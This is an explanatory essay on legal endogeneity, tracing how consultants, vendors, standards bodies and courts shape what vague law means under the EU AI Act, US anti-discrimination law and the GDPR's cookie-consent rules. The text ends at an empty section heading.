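# How compliance intermediaries reshape the meaning of AI regulation in practice

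## What legal endogeneity means and what the AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 9 contains one of its central safety duties. Developers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, will have to look for ways these systems could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take measures against them. Some risk will remain, and the measures must ensure that it "is judged to be acceptable", according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*.

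The clause does not specify who judges whether a risk is acceptable. The Act places the duty on the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The provider therefore judges first, and a regulator may or may not review that judgment later. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, notes that the Act sets no numeric thresholds for harms such as bias or intrusion into privacy, and expects developers, standards bodies and regulators to work them out over time. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe’s Proposed AI Act*, compared the drafts and found that the European Parliament had wanted the wording "reasonably judged to be acceptable", with outside experts and stakeholders taking part where relevant. The adopted article includes neither that wording nor the reference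 to experts and stakeholders.

Standard Intelligence's *Residual risk thresholds*, a compliance guide, assigns the decision to accept a residual risk to an "AI Governance Lead", who reviews the paperwork for each risk above a threshold, signs a formal acceptance and keeps it in an evidence pack. In Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 9 risk management system*, a vendor's blog post, the same clause becomes a duty to record who made the judgment, on what basis, and when they would revisit it. This is a fair reading, because Article 9 obliges providers to document their risk management, but the job title and the signature come from the advisers. A signature proves only that somebody accepted the risk and gives a regulator little information about how large the risk is.

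Legal endogeneity is the process by which regulated organisations and their advisers shape what a law means, until courts or regulators adopt their version. Law is "endogenous" (arising from within) on this theory because part of its content comes from the companies it regulates.

### How the process works

The sociologist of law Lauren Edelman set out the theory of legal endogeneity in *Working Law* (2016) to explain why inequality persists in US workplaces despite anti-discrimination policies. Virtually all companies have adopted such policies since the Civil Rights Act of 1964, yet women and minorities remain underrepresented, especially in senior positions, and tend to earn less.

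Her account begins with ambiguous law. When a statute forbids discrimination without specifying what an employer must do, the employer has to work that out. An AI provider is in much the same position with the phrase "judged to be acceptable".

Professionals then frame the problem for managers, few of whom read statutes. Lawyers, personnel specialists and consultants tell them what the law demands, how great the risk is and what would reduce it. Many of these professionals have a service to sell or a department to defend, which gives them some reason to exaggerate the risk. For example, Openlayer, whose software automates compliance with Article 9 of the AI Act through more than 100 tests and an audit trail, warns of fines of up to €30 million or 6% of global revenue. Those figures match the top fine in the Commission's 2021 draft, but Article 99 of the adopted Act caps the fine for breaching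 a provider's duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

The professionals usually recommend symbolic structures, which are policies, offices, training, audits or documents that signal attention to a law, whether or not they work. A complaints office, for example, can be symbolic in this sense and still settle complaints. Symbolic structures spread because companies copy one another, and because a firm without the usual policy begins to look negligent once its competitors have one. They can spread without anyone showing that they reduce discrimination or, in the case of AI, make a product safer.

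Inside the company, managers recast legal duties in terms of business aims such as efficiency, risk and reputation. Edelman's word for this is managerialization. The AI Act's vocabulary may make it easy. "Risk" in Article 9 means risk to people, while in a corporate risk register it commonly means risk to the company, and a team could slide from one to the other without noticing. (That is an inference from the wording; the duty does not apply yet.)

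Managerialization goes along with decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal structures and its practices, or between its practices and the result the law is meant to achieve. In the first case, engineers may ignore the company's policy on bias. In the second, they may follow it fully and still release a product that discriminates, which is harder to detect because everyone complied with the policy.

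Employees and others now assume the structures work as intended. A worker who sees a grievance procedure may conclude that the company treats people fairly, and never consult a lawyer. If the worker does sue, lawyers on both sides argue about whether the procedure existed and whether the worker used it, so the case that reaches the judge centres on the company's own policies.

The last step is legal deference, in which a court, regulator or statute accepts a compliance structure as evidence of compliance without checking that it works. Edelman argues that judges infer fair treatment from the presence of policies, personnel manuals and diversity training, and so condone practices that fall well short of the law's ideals. Other employers can then rely on the same inference. By this point, employers and their advisers have largely resolved the legal ambiguity that started the process.

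Legal endogeneity occurs only if inspectors routinely accept symbolic compliance, meaning structures that look compliant but do little for the law's purpose. A risk file with no real risk management behind it is an example. If an inspector notices the problem and fines the provider, the law's meaning doesn't change. But if inspectors routinely accept such files, the phrase "judged to be acceptable" comes to mean "signed off by somebody" for every provider, including those who would have done more.

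All broadly worded law needs someone to give content to words like "reasonable". Courts have long looked to what careful firms do, and a practice that engineers have worked out may be better than anything a parliament could draft. This is compatible with the theory of legal endogeneity. The important question is whether the authority checks the practice before accepting it. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), part of a symposium on Edelman's book, raises two questions for further research that bear directly on the AI Act: under what conditions symbolic structures might be effective, and whether legal reform can limit the effects of endogeneity.

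The law on medical devices, from which the Commission took much of its first draft of Article 9, provides a European precedent. Fraser and Bello y Villarino describe the dispute over its requirement that manufacturers reduce risk "as far as possible". Under the international standard on risk management for devices, this left some room for considering cost. In 2010 the Commission objected, and the standards body clarified that manufacturers in Europe could not take economic considerations into account. The trade group of the private bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers should stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep the economic analysis but put it in a separate document. A manufacturer that followed this advice would have an official file that omitted part of its reasoning, which is a clear example of decoupling.

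Later practice in certifying devices comes closer to endogeneity. Assessors now take "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer has reduced risk as far as possible, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino think "state of the art" there means something like current good practice in the industry. They expected the same under the AI Act, but they were reasoning by analogy and writing about a draft. The enacted Article 9 drops both "as far as possible" and the reference to the state of the art, although Article 8, which governs how providers meet all the high-risk requirements, still refers to the state of the art.

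### Who the intermediaries are and who pays them

A compliance intermediary is anyone between the lawmaker and the regulated company who interprets, sells, checks or certifies compliance. Consultants and law firms interpret the rules for the companies that pay them. Software vendors sell tools and templates to the same companies. Auditors check a system or a set of procedures, usually for a fee from the company they audit. Standards bodies write technical instructions for engineers. Their funding includes members' fees, sales of standards and public grants, and the experts on their committees often work for companies with an interest in the result.

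Notified bodies are organisations, often private, that a member state has designated to check certain high-risk systems before they are sold. For systems under the Commission's direct supervision, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has the Commission entrust the check to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf but is paid directly by the provider. The Commission can withdraw the task with immediate effect if the body performs it badly, so paying for the check does not give the provider control over it. The checked party still funds the check, however, and most other intermediaries work under contracts that the Commission does not oversee.

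A company facing a vague duty needs help, and a consultant's advice may well identify hazards that its own engineers missed. But the company mostly wants assurance that it will satisfy a regulator, and the people the AI system may harm have no part in the sale.

### The AI Act in outline

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a short list of practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work and in schools. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet strict conditions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Lower-risk systems such as chatbots are subject to transparency requirements, and the many remaining systems, such as spam filters, have no mandatory requirements under the Act. General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are subject to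 separate requirements.

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider. The deployer, who uses the system in its work, has a lighter set. If a software firm sells a hiring tool to a bank, the firm is the provider and the bank the deployer. The core requirements are these:

- Article 9, risk management: find, reduce and keep reviewing risks throughout the system's life.
- Article 10, data: use training, validation and testing data that meet quality criteria, and examine them for bias.
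- Article 11, technical documentation: draw up a file that demonstrates compliance to authorities and notified bodies.
- Article 12, record-keeping: build the system so that it logs events automatically.
- Article 13, transparency: give deployers the information they need to understand and use the system properly.
- Article 14, human oversight: design the system so that people can supervise it, and override or stop it.
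- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: reach an appropriate level of each and keep it.

A company can meet some of these duties by producing documents. Others concern how the system behaves, and they are written in vague terms such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "adequate". Article 9 is firmer on one point. Providers must test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and thresholds they have defined beforehand. This stops them from picking the measure after seeing the result, although they still choose the metrics and thresholds themselves.

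Before a high-risk system is sold, the provider or an outside body must check it against these requirements in a conformity assessment. A provider can also follow a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal cites that standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the legal duties it covers. This presumption of conformity is a form of legal deference. In Edelman's account, deference enters at the end, through judges who may hardly notice it, whereas EU legislators wrote it openly into the statute from the beginning, which makes it easier to see and perhaps easier to defend. It also makes the content of the standard very important.

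National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since the 2026 amendment, the Office alone also supervises many systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, order access to a system and impose fines. It can also close a case by making a company's own commitments binding, but it must reject commitments that cannot ensure effective compliance. The law's design suggests that this is a second point at which the regulator could defer to companies, though it must at least examine the substance of their commitments.

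### The 2026 amendment and the timetable

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing with updates to October 2026, dates the regulation's adoption to 29 May 2026, but the official text records the Parliament's vote on 16 June, the Council's decision on 29 June and the signature on 8 July. The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

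| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans on AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; rules on notified bodies |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, apart from those for high-risk systems |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 9 to 15 and related duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit |
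| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in products under EU safety law, such as medical devices |

Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. If one unit was on the market by then, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. Providers therefore have a reason to launch early. For systems meant for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

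The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment frameworks, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected. So legislators postponed the duties partly because the intermediaries were not ready to translate them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic, a way for the EU to gain time.

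The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as best they could, a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. After companies complained about the burden, the article was amended. It now requires measures that "support the development" of AI literacy, and adds that companies need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. This changed the substance of the duty, because compliance now depends more on taking measures and less on what staff end up knowing. Edelman's theory describes courts drifting towards such a reading over years, whereas here the legislature made the change itself by openly amending the law.

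## US employers and anti-discrimination law since 1964

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate in hiring, dismissal and other employment decisions because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The statute does not define discrimination or require employers to write policies, open equal-opportunity offices or train managers. Many large US employers did all three within a generation, and in 1998 the Supreme Court made another of their structures, the internal complaints procedure, part of a legal defence. Edelman built her theory on this history. Other sociologists have used decades of workplace records to test some of the same structures, and some of their results do not fit the theory.

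### From a short ban to a personnel programme

Companies that sold to the federal government were the first to act. President Kennedy's 1961 order required them to take affirmative action, meaning active steps to recruit and promote people whom employers had shut out. Big military contractors responded by creating special positions for the task, according to *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006). In 1971 the agency that oversaw contractors specified what their affirmative action plans should contain. Each year contractors had to review their workforce, set goals for women and minorities based on the labour market, and sketch a timetable. They also had to put an official in charge who had authority, resources and access to top management.

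Employers without federal contracts had only the general wording of Title VII to guide them, along with interpretations by courts and agencies, such as the four-fifths rule, a rough test for suspicious hiring rates. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* traces how employers responded from 1961 to 1996. In the 1970s, the rules were vague but actively enforced, so employers who could not tell what would satisfy the government hired specialists to design programmes for them. When the Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, the programmes survived because the specialists by then worked inside the companies and had reason to defend them. The specialists began to present much the same practices as diversity management, which they justified by its benefits to the business. This is a fairly pure case of managerialization, since a legal duty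 acquired a business rationale that could outlast the legal pressure.

Diversity training has similar origins. A handful of major corporations created "sensitivity" courses in the mid-1970s, after the first consent decrees and court orders on equal opportunity. By the late 1980s, trainers and psychologists had developed modules on the law, bias and communication across cultures. Some trainers defined diversity so broadly that it included parents and smokers, whom federal civil rights law does not cover. Critics, including Edelman, argued that this drew attention away from the groups the law does protect.

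Grievance procedures for non-union employees also spread, although Title VII did not require them. Edelman (1990), in *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance*, argues that the civil rights mandates of the 1960s made arbitrary management look illegitimate, and that employers responded by giving their staff formal ways to complain, even without a lawsuit or court order. This pressure was strongest on large employers, those close to the public sector and those with a distinct personnel department.

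### How advice became law

Some of the advice employers received exaggerated their legal risk. One example was advice about wrongful discharge, a body of state law separate from Title VII. Under one version of it, a dismissed employee could argue that a reassuring line in the personnel manual amounted to a promise of job security. *Professional Construction of Law* (1992), by Edelman, Steven Abraham and Howard Erlanger, compared what journals for personnel managers and practising lawyers published about this risk with what was happening in the courts, and found that the journals greatly inflated it. Both professions stood to gain from the exaggeration. The study measured only what professionals published, so it does not show how many managers believed them.

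*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), by Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Erlanger, traces the grievance procedure from personnel journals to the courts, using the personnel literature, survey data from 346 organisations on when they adopted such procedures, and an analysis of court decisions. Personnel writers recommended the procedures as protection against discrimination suits at a time when courts gave employers little credit for having them. Employers adopted them anyway, and judges later began to treat them as a sign of fair treatment, which made the advice correct. The article calls the belief that the procedures protected employers a rational myth, a shared story about the sensible thing to do that spreads before anybody has shown it to be correct. None of this required bad faith, since an employer could sincerely think the law called for a grievance procedure some years before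 a judge agreed.

*When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) provides the broadest evidence on the courts. The researchers coded how judges handled structures such as grievance procedures, evaluation procedures and anti-harassment policies in a sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination decisions from 1965 to 1999. At the lowest level, the judge merely referred to the structure; at the next, the judge treated it as relevant to whether the employer had discriminated. The researchers recorded deference only if the judge inferred from the structure's presence that the employer had not discriminated, without examining whether it was adequate. A judge who examined a complaints procedure, found that it worked and then ruled for the employer would not count as deferring.

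Judges' deference grew over the period. It was most likely when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required the judge to rule on something that cannot be observed directly, such as the employer's motive. Judges have little direct evidence of what a manager was thinking, so an orderly evaluation file can influence their decision. Regulators may face a similar difficulty under the AI Act when they ask whether a provider judged a risk properly, though the analogy is limited because regulators can test the product.

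Krieger, Best and Edelman returned to the same decisions in 2015 to study how judges reason from symbolic compliance. The title of their article, *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, is also its conclusion, and the article ends with recommendations for judges, lawyers and policy makers. It was the third article from one data set, so its agreement with the 2011 study is not independent confirmation.

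### The Faragher and Ellerth defence

In June 1998 the Supreme Court held in *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* and *Burlington Industries v. Ellerth* that employers are liable for sexual harassment by supervisors, but have a defence if the supervisor took no tangible action against the employee, such as dismissal or demotion. The employer must prove both that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and correct it promptly, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the opportunities the employer provided, typically a complaints procedure, or to avoid harm in some other way.

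In 1986, the Court held in *Meritor Savings Bank v. Vinson* that having a grievance procedure, which the employee had not used, did not by itself protect the bank from liability. That procedure apparently required her to complain first to her supervisor, the man she accused. In 1998, the Court wrote in *Ellerth* that Title VII was designed to encourage "antiharassment policies and effective grievance mechanisms", though Congress had mentioned neither in the ban itself. Employers could now defend themselves in court by citing procedures that personnel departments had developed.

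As written, the defence requires an employer to show reasonable care, so it falls short of full legal deference. The Court applied that test with some rigour. Boca Raton had a policy against harassment, but the city lost because it had not circulated the policy among the beach staff, who included the lifeguard Beth Ann Faragher, and the policy gave no assurance that an employee could bypass a harassing supervisor. The second part of the defence is easier to satisfy. According to the Court, proof that the employee unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure will normally be enough, which shifts much of the argument from what the supervisor did to whether the employee reported it. The legal scholar Joanna Grossman argued in *The Culture of Compliance* (2003) that lower courts had come to reward employers for having policies and procedures, with too little attention to whether these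 prevented harassment.

The timing also tells against treating the 1998 decisions as the origin of deference. The 2011 sample ends in 1999, so lower courts can have applied the new defence in only a few of its cases. The Supreme Court seems to have confirmed and formalised a habit that other federal judges already had. (In some states, by contrast, legislators have written credit for compliance programmes directly into AI laws.)

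### Which measures changed who became a manager

Kalev and colleagues studied what policies did inside companies, which court opinions do not reveal. They used the annual reports that larger private employers must send to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII. These reports give the race, ethnicity and sex of employees in nine broad job categories, including management. The researchers combined them with interviews in which personnel managers said when their workplace had adopted, and in some cases dropped, each of seven measures. The combined records cover 708 workplaces between 1971 and 2002, with a median of 25 years of data for each.

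The analysis compared each workplace with itself, with and without a measure, and adjusted for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year. This keeps lasting differences between companies, such as one having always been more welcoming to women, from being mistaken for effects of the measure. The outcome was the odds that a manager belonged to a particular group, calculated as the group's share of managers divided by everyone else's share. The model estimated a coefficient, β, for the change in the logarithm of those odds, and (e^β − 1) × 100 gives the percentage change in the odds. For black women, β was 0.242 after an employer created a diversity committee, so the odds that a manager was a black woman rose by 27%.

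The table shows the change in these odds associated with each measure. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Rating managers on diversity | +6% | – | −8% |
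| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

The plans, committees and staff in the first three rows make somebody responsible for progress, and none had a significant negative effect on any of the three groups. Training and ratings, which aim to correct individual managers' bias, did worst. Yet by 2002 more of the workplaces offered diversity training (39%) than had a committee (19%) or full-time staff (11%). The EEOC had published a list of best practices in 1998, but Kalev and colleagues remark that such lists are at best "best guesses".

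The percentages make the changes look larger than they were, because some groups started from very low numbers. In the average workplace that set up a committee, the estimated share of managers who were black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8%, and the share who were white women rose from 23% to 26.2%.

Affirmative action plans and diversity committees are symbolic structures in Edelman's sense, but here they appear to have worked. Kalev and colleagues explain this with Max Weber's idea that an organisation pursues a new goal only if it makes specialists with authority responsible for it. Where no one in particular is responsible for diversity, managers attend to their production targets and the policy decouples from practice. The effects of combining these structures with other programmes fit this explanation. Mentoring had no measurable benefit for black women in workplaces where nobody was responsible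 for diversity, but it helped them a great deal where somebody was. Training also did more for white women in workplaces with a plan, a committee or diversity staff.

Earlier research that Kalev and colleagues review also shows that an unconvincing document can have real effects. Jonathan Leonard studied 3,091 federal contractors with affirmative action plans and found that almost none ever met their wildly optimistic hiring goals, yet the goals still increased the employment of white women, black women and black men. Edelman and Stephen Petterson found that equal-opportunity departments did not increase diversity directly, but they expanded targeted recruitment, which did. Checking only whether the goals were realistic, or only whether the departments had a direct effect, would have missed these benefits.

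Some results from the same data support Edelman. Kalev and colleagues counted each workplace's formal personnel policies, including job descriptions, performance evaluations, pay grades and guidelines on hiring and dismissal. Each additional policy was associated with odds about 1.5% lower for black women and for black men. Judges have often treated such formality as a sign of fairness. Grievance procedures were not among the seven measures, so the 2006 study does not test the structure at the centre of the 1998 defence. Dobbin and Kalev later tested it in *The Promise and Peril of Sexual Harassment Programs* (2019), using data from 805 companies over 32 years. They found that harassment grievance procedures preceded a fall in the number of women managers, whereas harassment training for managers preceded a rise. If they are right, the structure that courts credit most readily may have done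 harm, and training should be judged less sweepingly than the 2006 results suggest.

Outside pressure also mattered. After a workplace's first discrimination lawsuit, the odds rose by about 15% for white women, 4% for black women and 3% for black men. After a first compliance review, in which federal officials examined a contractor's affirmative action record, they rose by about 8% for white women and for black men. Holding a government contract, which made a workplace subject to the affirmative action rules, brought no significant gain to any of these groups once the model controlled for the other factors. This suggests that inspections had an effect beyond that of the rules themselves.

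The measures were not randomly assigned, so other changes at the same employers could explain some of the results. A new chief executive might set up a committee and promote more women in the same year, and the model could then attribute the executive's effect to the committee. The researchers controlled for the share of women and minorities in top management, which helps but does not capture a change in executives' attitudes. Interviewees also had to date decisions from decades earlier, although the findings held when the researchers used only the years from 1990. The reports put everyone above first-line supervisor into one category, so the study cannot show whether anyone reached an executive position. The legal setting has also changed, as President Trump revoked the 1965 order that imposed the contractors' affirmative action duties in January 2025.

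### The argument over *Working Law*

Edelman's theory and these findings conflict less than they seem to. Judges can neither ignore all compliance structures nor safely defer to them all, because the evidence suggests that some work and others don't. A committee with a mandate helps, while a stand-alone course mostly does not. A judge who looks only at whether a structure exists will give an employer the same credit for either one, so employers have little legal reason to choose the measure that works, which is often more demanding.

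The sharper disagreement is about how much the theory explains. In an endorsement of Edelman's book, Charles Epp praises it for tracing much of the path of civil rights policy to one force, the interests of major employers and their managers' efforts to protect employment practices from challenge. The history of the specialists complicates this strong thesis. They worked for employers, but they also kept equal-opportunity programmes going when the government had lost interest, and the full-time staff among them seem to have changed who got promoted.

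In *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay in the symposium on Edelman's book, Robin Stryker accepts that managerialization can explain why civil rights law does little to reduce inequality at work, but denies that it always harms race and gender equality. Managerialization may have been harmless or even helpful when affirmative action survived under the name of diversity management, because a business case protected programmes that a purely legal case might not have. Stryker still argues that market capitalism and the liberal legal order typically reinforce each other in ways that make managerialization harmful, and that they also block reforms that would curb judicial deference.

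*Structure, Agency, and Working Law*, from the same symposium, raises the question of how power affects which symbols of compliance become common. The adoption figures suggest a partial answer. A training course takes a manager away from work for a day, while a diversity officer with access to the chief executive can question that manager's decisions all year. Companies may well have found the course easier to accept. The same could happen under the AI Act, where a signature on a risk file will restrict a provider less than an official who can stop a product launch, though this is only an analogy.

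The harm done by judicial deference is harder to establish than its growth. Most disputes end without a written opinion, so a sample of opinions leaves out employees who settled, gave up or never found a lawyer. The mix of cases also changed between 1965 and 1999, and a judge in a later case may have said nothing about a policy's quality because the employee's lawyer never challenged it. More fundamentally, the coding records that a judge did not check a policy, which does not show that the judge was wrong. Some of the employers who won this way had probably treated the plaintiff fairly.

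White men's share of management jobs fell over much the same period in which judicial deference grew, from 81% in 1971 to 61% in 2002 in the average workplace that Kalev and colleagues studied. It might have fallen further if judges had examined employers' policies more closely, but the court sample contains no workplace records to test this. The best evidence that deference did harm is indirect. Lawsuits were among the few things followed by gains for white women, black women and black men, so if deference made suits easier for employers to defeat, it weakened a form of pressure that had been working.

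## Privacy compliance under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. It has applied since May 2018, and fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. Like Title VII, it leaves the people who apply it to decide much of what it requires. Article 25 requires privacy "by design and by default" but gives engineers little guidance on what a compliant design looks like. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), the American law professor Ari Waldman applies Edelman's theory to privacy compliance and argues that trainings, audits and paper trails had begun to replace real protection for users.

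### Inside the privacy trade

Waldman interviewed privacy officers, lawyers, engineers and executives of software vendors, many of whom he met at industry conferences. He also ran a survey, watched product demonstrations and joined webinars. He does not say how many interviews he conducted, and much of his material is American, so the study is better evidence of how some people in the trade think than of how common their views are.

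The privacy professionals and lawyers interviewed knew that "risk" in the GDPR means risk to the people whose data a company holds. But a deputy general counsel said that many of the risk programmes he had seen dealt more with fines, lawsuits and reputational damage. Eleven of thirteen compliance professionals agreed with a New York executive who said, "we document everything so we have a log when someone comes after us". So far, the AI Act's wording only suggests a similar shift from risks to people to risks to the company, whereas privacy practitioners described the shift themselves.

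Engineers interpreted the law in their own way. In a 2018 study, Waldman found that chief privacy officers tended to talk about users' trust, whereas many engineers thought of privacy as deciding which choices to give users. The engineers often settled privacy questions case by case and prioritized speed and efficiency. Because engineers build the product, users get their version of privacy. Formal reviews did not necessarily correct it. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead".

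Software vendors can spread one such reading to many companies at once. Their engineers pick out the duties that code can handle, such as keeping records of data use, and build templates around them. A client that completes the templates may never consider whether it should collect the data at all. A directory published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, profiled 51 privacy technology vendors in 2017 and 192 in 2018. This is a 276% rise, although Waldman, writing for the academic blog ProMarket, calls it "nearly 400 percent". Part of the growth may reflect a more thorough directory.

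Almost 72% of vendors presented their products at some point as achieving GDPR compliance in general, according to the same post, yet most products covered two or three of the law's many requirements at best. JLINC Labs, a Californian firm with 13 employees and no lawyers, said that its software "makes it easy to comply with any data-related legislation". (Some vendors now sell AI Act compliance in much the same way.)

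### Which steps Waldman documented

Waldman's evidence is strongest on the early steps of endogeneity: vague law, advice framed around the company's risk, and checklists that professionals share at conferences. Surveys he cites offer some support for the next step, in which people mistake the structures for actual privacy protection. In research by Joseph Turow and colleagues, more than half of the Americans surveyed believed that a company with a privacy policy does not share customers' information with anyone. A privacy policy only describes what the company does with data, which may include selling it.

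Waldman's examples of legal deference come from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. A 2011 settlement required Google to submit regular outside assessments of its privacy programme. In the redacted version of the first assessment, Waldman found that the assessor had supported its conclusions with Google's own answers to the assessor's questions. If the FTC accepted those answers as proof, it came close to deference in Edelman's strict sense.

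Other examples are weaker. In a case against the retailer Toysmart, the FTC mentioned that the company held a privacy seal, which is a mere reference on Edelman's scale. The FTC later sued TRUSTe, a company that issued such seals, for skipping the annual rechecks it had promised. In two data security cases, the FTC cited industry standards for encryption to show that companies had fallen short of them. Waldman describes the FTC's 2019 order against Facebook as continuing the pattern, because it let the assessor work entirely from documents supplied by the company. But the FTC had tightened the check, at least on paper. When it announced the order, it said that assessors had to gather and test evidence themselves and could not rely primarily on management's assertions.

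Waldman warns that deference could occur under the GDPR but acknowledges that it is too early to assess. He points out that the regulation requires many companies to appoint a data protection officer and to write impact assessments for high-risk uses of data. These structures could become symbolic, but requiring an impact assessment does not commit a legislature to accepting a bad one.

Waldman looks for endogeneity in legislation in a later article, *Privacy, Practice, and Performance*. Within about four years, US legislators introduced eleven comprehensive privacy proposals in Congress and 39 bills in 28 states. Most of them combined individual rights with internal compliance programmes. He argues that years of corporate and regulatory habit had made this model seem the natural one. Legislators may also have copied the GDPR or California's privacy law, as other scholars think, and we cannot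 tell which explanation is right from the similarity of the bills alone.

### The case for privacy professionals

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan reached a more hopeful view after interviewing chief privacy officers regarded as leaders in the field. According to Waldman's summary, these officers treated legal rules as a minimum, and several of the Americans described themselves as stewards of other people's data. In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared the United States with Germany, France, Spain and the United Kingdom. They found the strongest privacy management in the United States and Germany, where the law was fairly open-ended. In France and Spain, where the rules were more detailed, companies tended towards formal compliance.

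Waldman wants regulators to replace vague terms with specific rules, but Bamberger and Mulligan think that an open-ended law can strengthen privacy officers if the regulator is active, because companies then need someone senior who can anticipate what the regulator will object to. Similarly, diversity programmes in US workplaces worked better when somebody with authority was responsible for them. However, one chief privacy officer told Waldman that specific requirements would help, because executives find it hard to argue with "look, we have to do this".

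Practitioners have also defended the paperwork. Al Gidari, a privacy lawyer who represented Google in the FTC's 2011 investigation, told Axios for *The privacy smokescreen* that assessments work well because employees lose their jobs, and companies face prosecution, when they fail. He also made the fair point that nobody could formally audit dozens of products regularly. But his defence depends on the consequences of failure being serious, and he himself wanted much higher penalties, noting that Facebook's share price rose after the FTC fined it $5 billion.

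The two bodies of research conflict less than they appear to. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers about their own work, before the GDPR applied. Waldman also interviewed engineers, and a company can easily employ a committed privacy officer whose views never reach the people writing the code. Neither set of interviews can show what happened to users' data, so it helps to look at something researchers can inspect from outside the company. The cookie banner is the most thoroughly studied example.

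### How a banner came to stand for consent

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often so that advertisers can track the person from site to site. The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires consent for any cookie that the service does not strictly need. The GDPR defines that consent as freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and requires a clear affirmative act. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. In 2019 the EU Court of Justice confirmed that a box ticked in advance does not count as consent.

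Website owners had to design a consent banner based on this definition, and many preferred not to do it themselves. *On dark patterns and manipulation of website publishers by CMP* (2022) attributes this reluctance to fines and the fear of a damaged reputation, which created a market for consent management platforms. These firms provide software that displays the banner and records the visitor's answer. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of European websites using such a platform rose from 11.6% in 2018 to 40.3% in 2024.

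Many platforms follow the Transparency and Consent Framework, a standard written by IAB Europe, the trade association for online advertising. *To Be or Not to Be (in the EU)* (2024) describes how it works. The platform shows the visitor a list of purposes, such as personalised advertising, and a list of companies that want the data. It converts the visitor's choices into a short code called the consent string, which it stores in the browser. The website and the advertising companies then read the string to find out what they may do.

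For an advertising company, "consent" thus came to mean a particular value in a string. The company never meets the user and cannot tell whether the banner was fair. IAB Europe wrote the list of purposes and decided which ones a company could pursue without consent by claiming a "legitimate interest", a separate legal ground in the GDPR. Refusal depends heavily on trusting advertising companies. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) explains that sites can still contact these companies as usual after an opt-out, attach a flag that records it, and leave them to discard the data.

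Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, tested whether consent banners complied with the law. In September 2019 they collected the designs of the five most common consent platforms from 680 of the most visited websites in the UK. They set three minimum conditions: the visitor had to consent through an explicit act, rejecting everything had to be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box could be pre-ticked. Only 11.8% of the sites met all three.

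The researchers then showed different banners to 40 people as they browsed. Removing the opt-out button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Quantcast, one of the largest consent platforms, had reported in the same period that over 90% of users consented. The study's sample was small, but its results suggest that such a high rate is poor evidence of what people want, because the rate depends heavily on the banner's design.

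The string could also misstate the user's choice. Nouwens and colleagues cite research by Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos, which found that roughly a tenth of 1,426 websites sent advertisers a consent signal before the visitor had chosen anything. This is a very literal form of decoupling, because the sites recorded consent that visitors had not given.

### The case against IAB Europe

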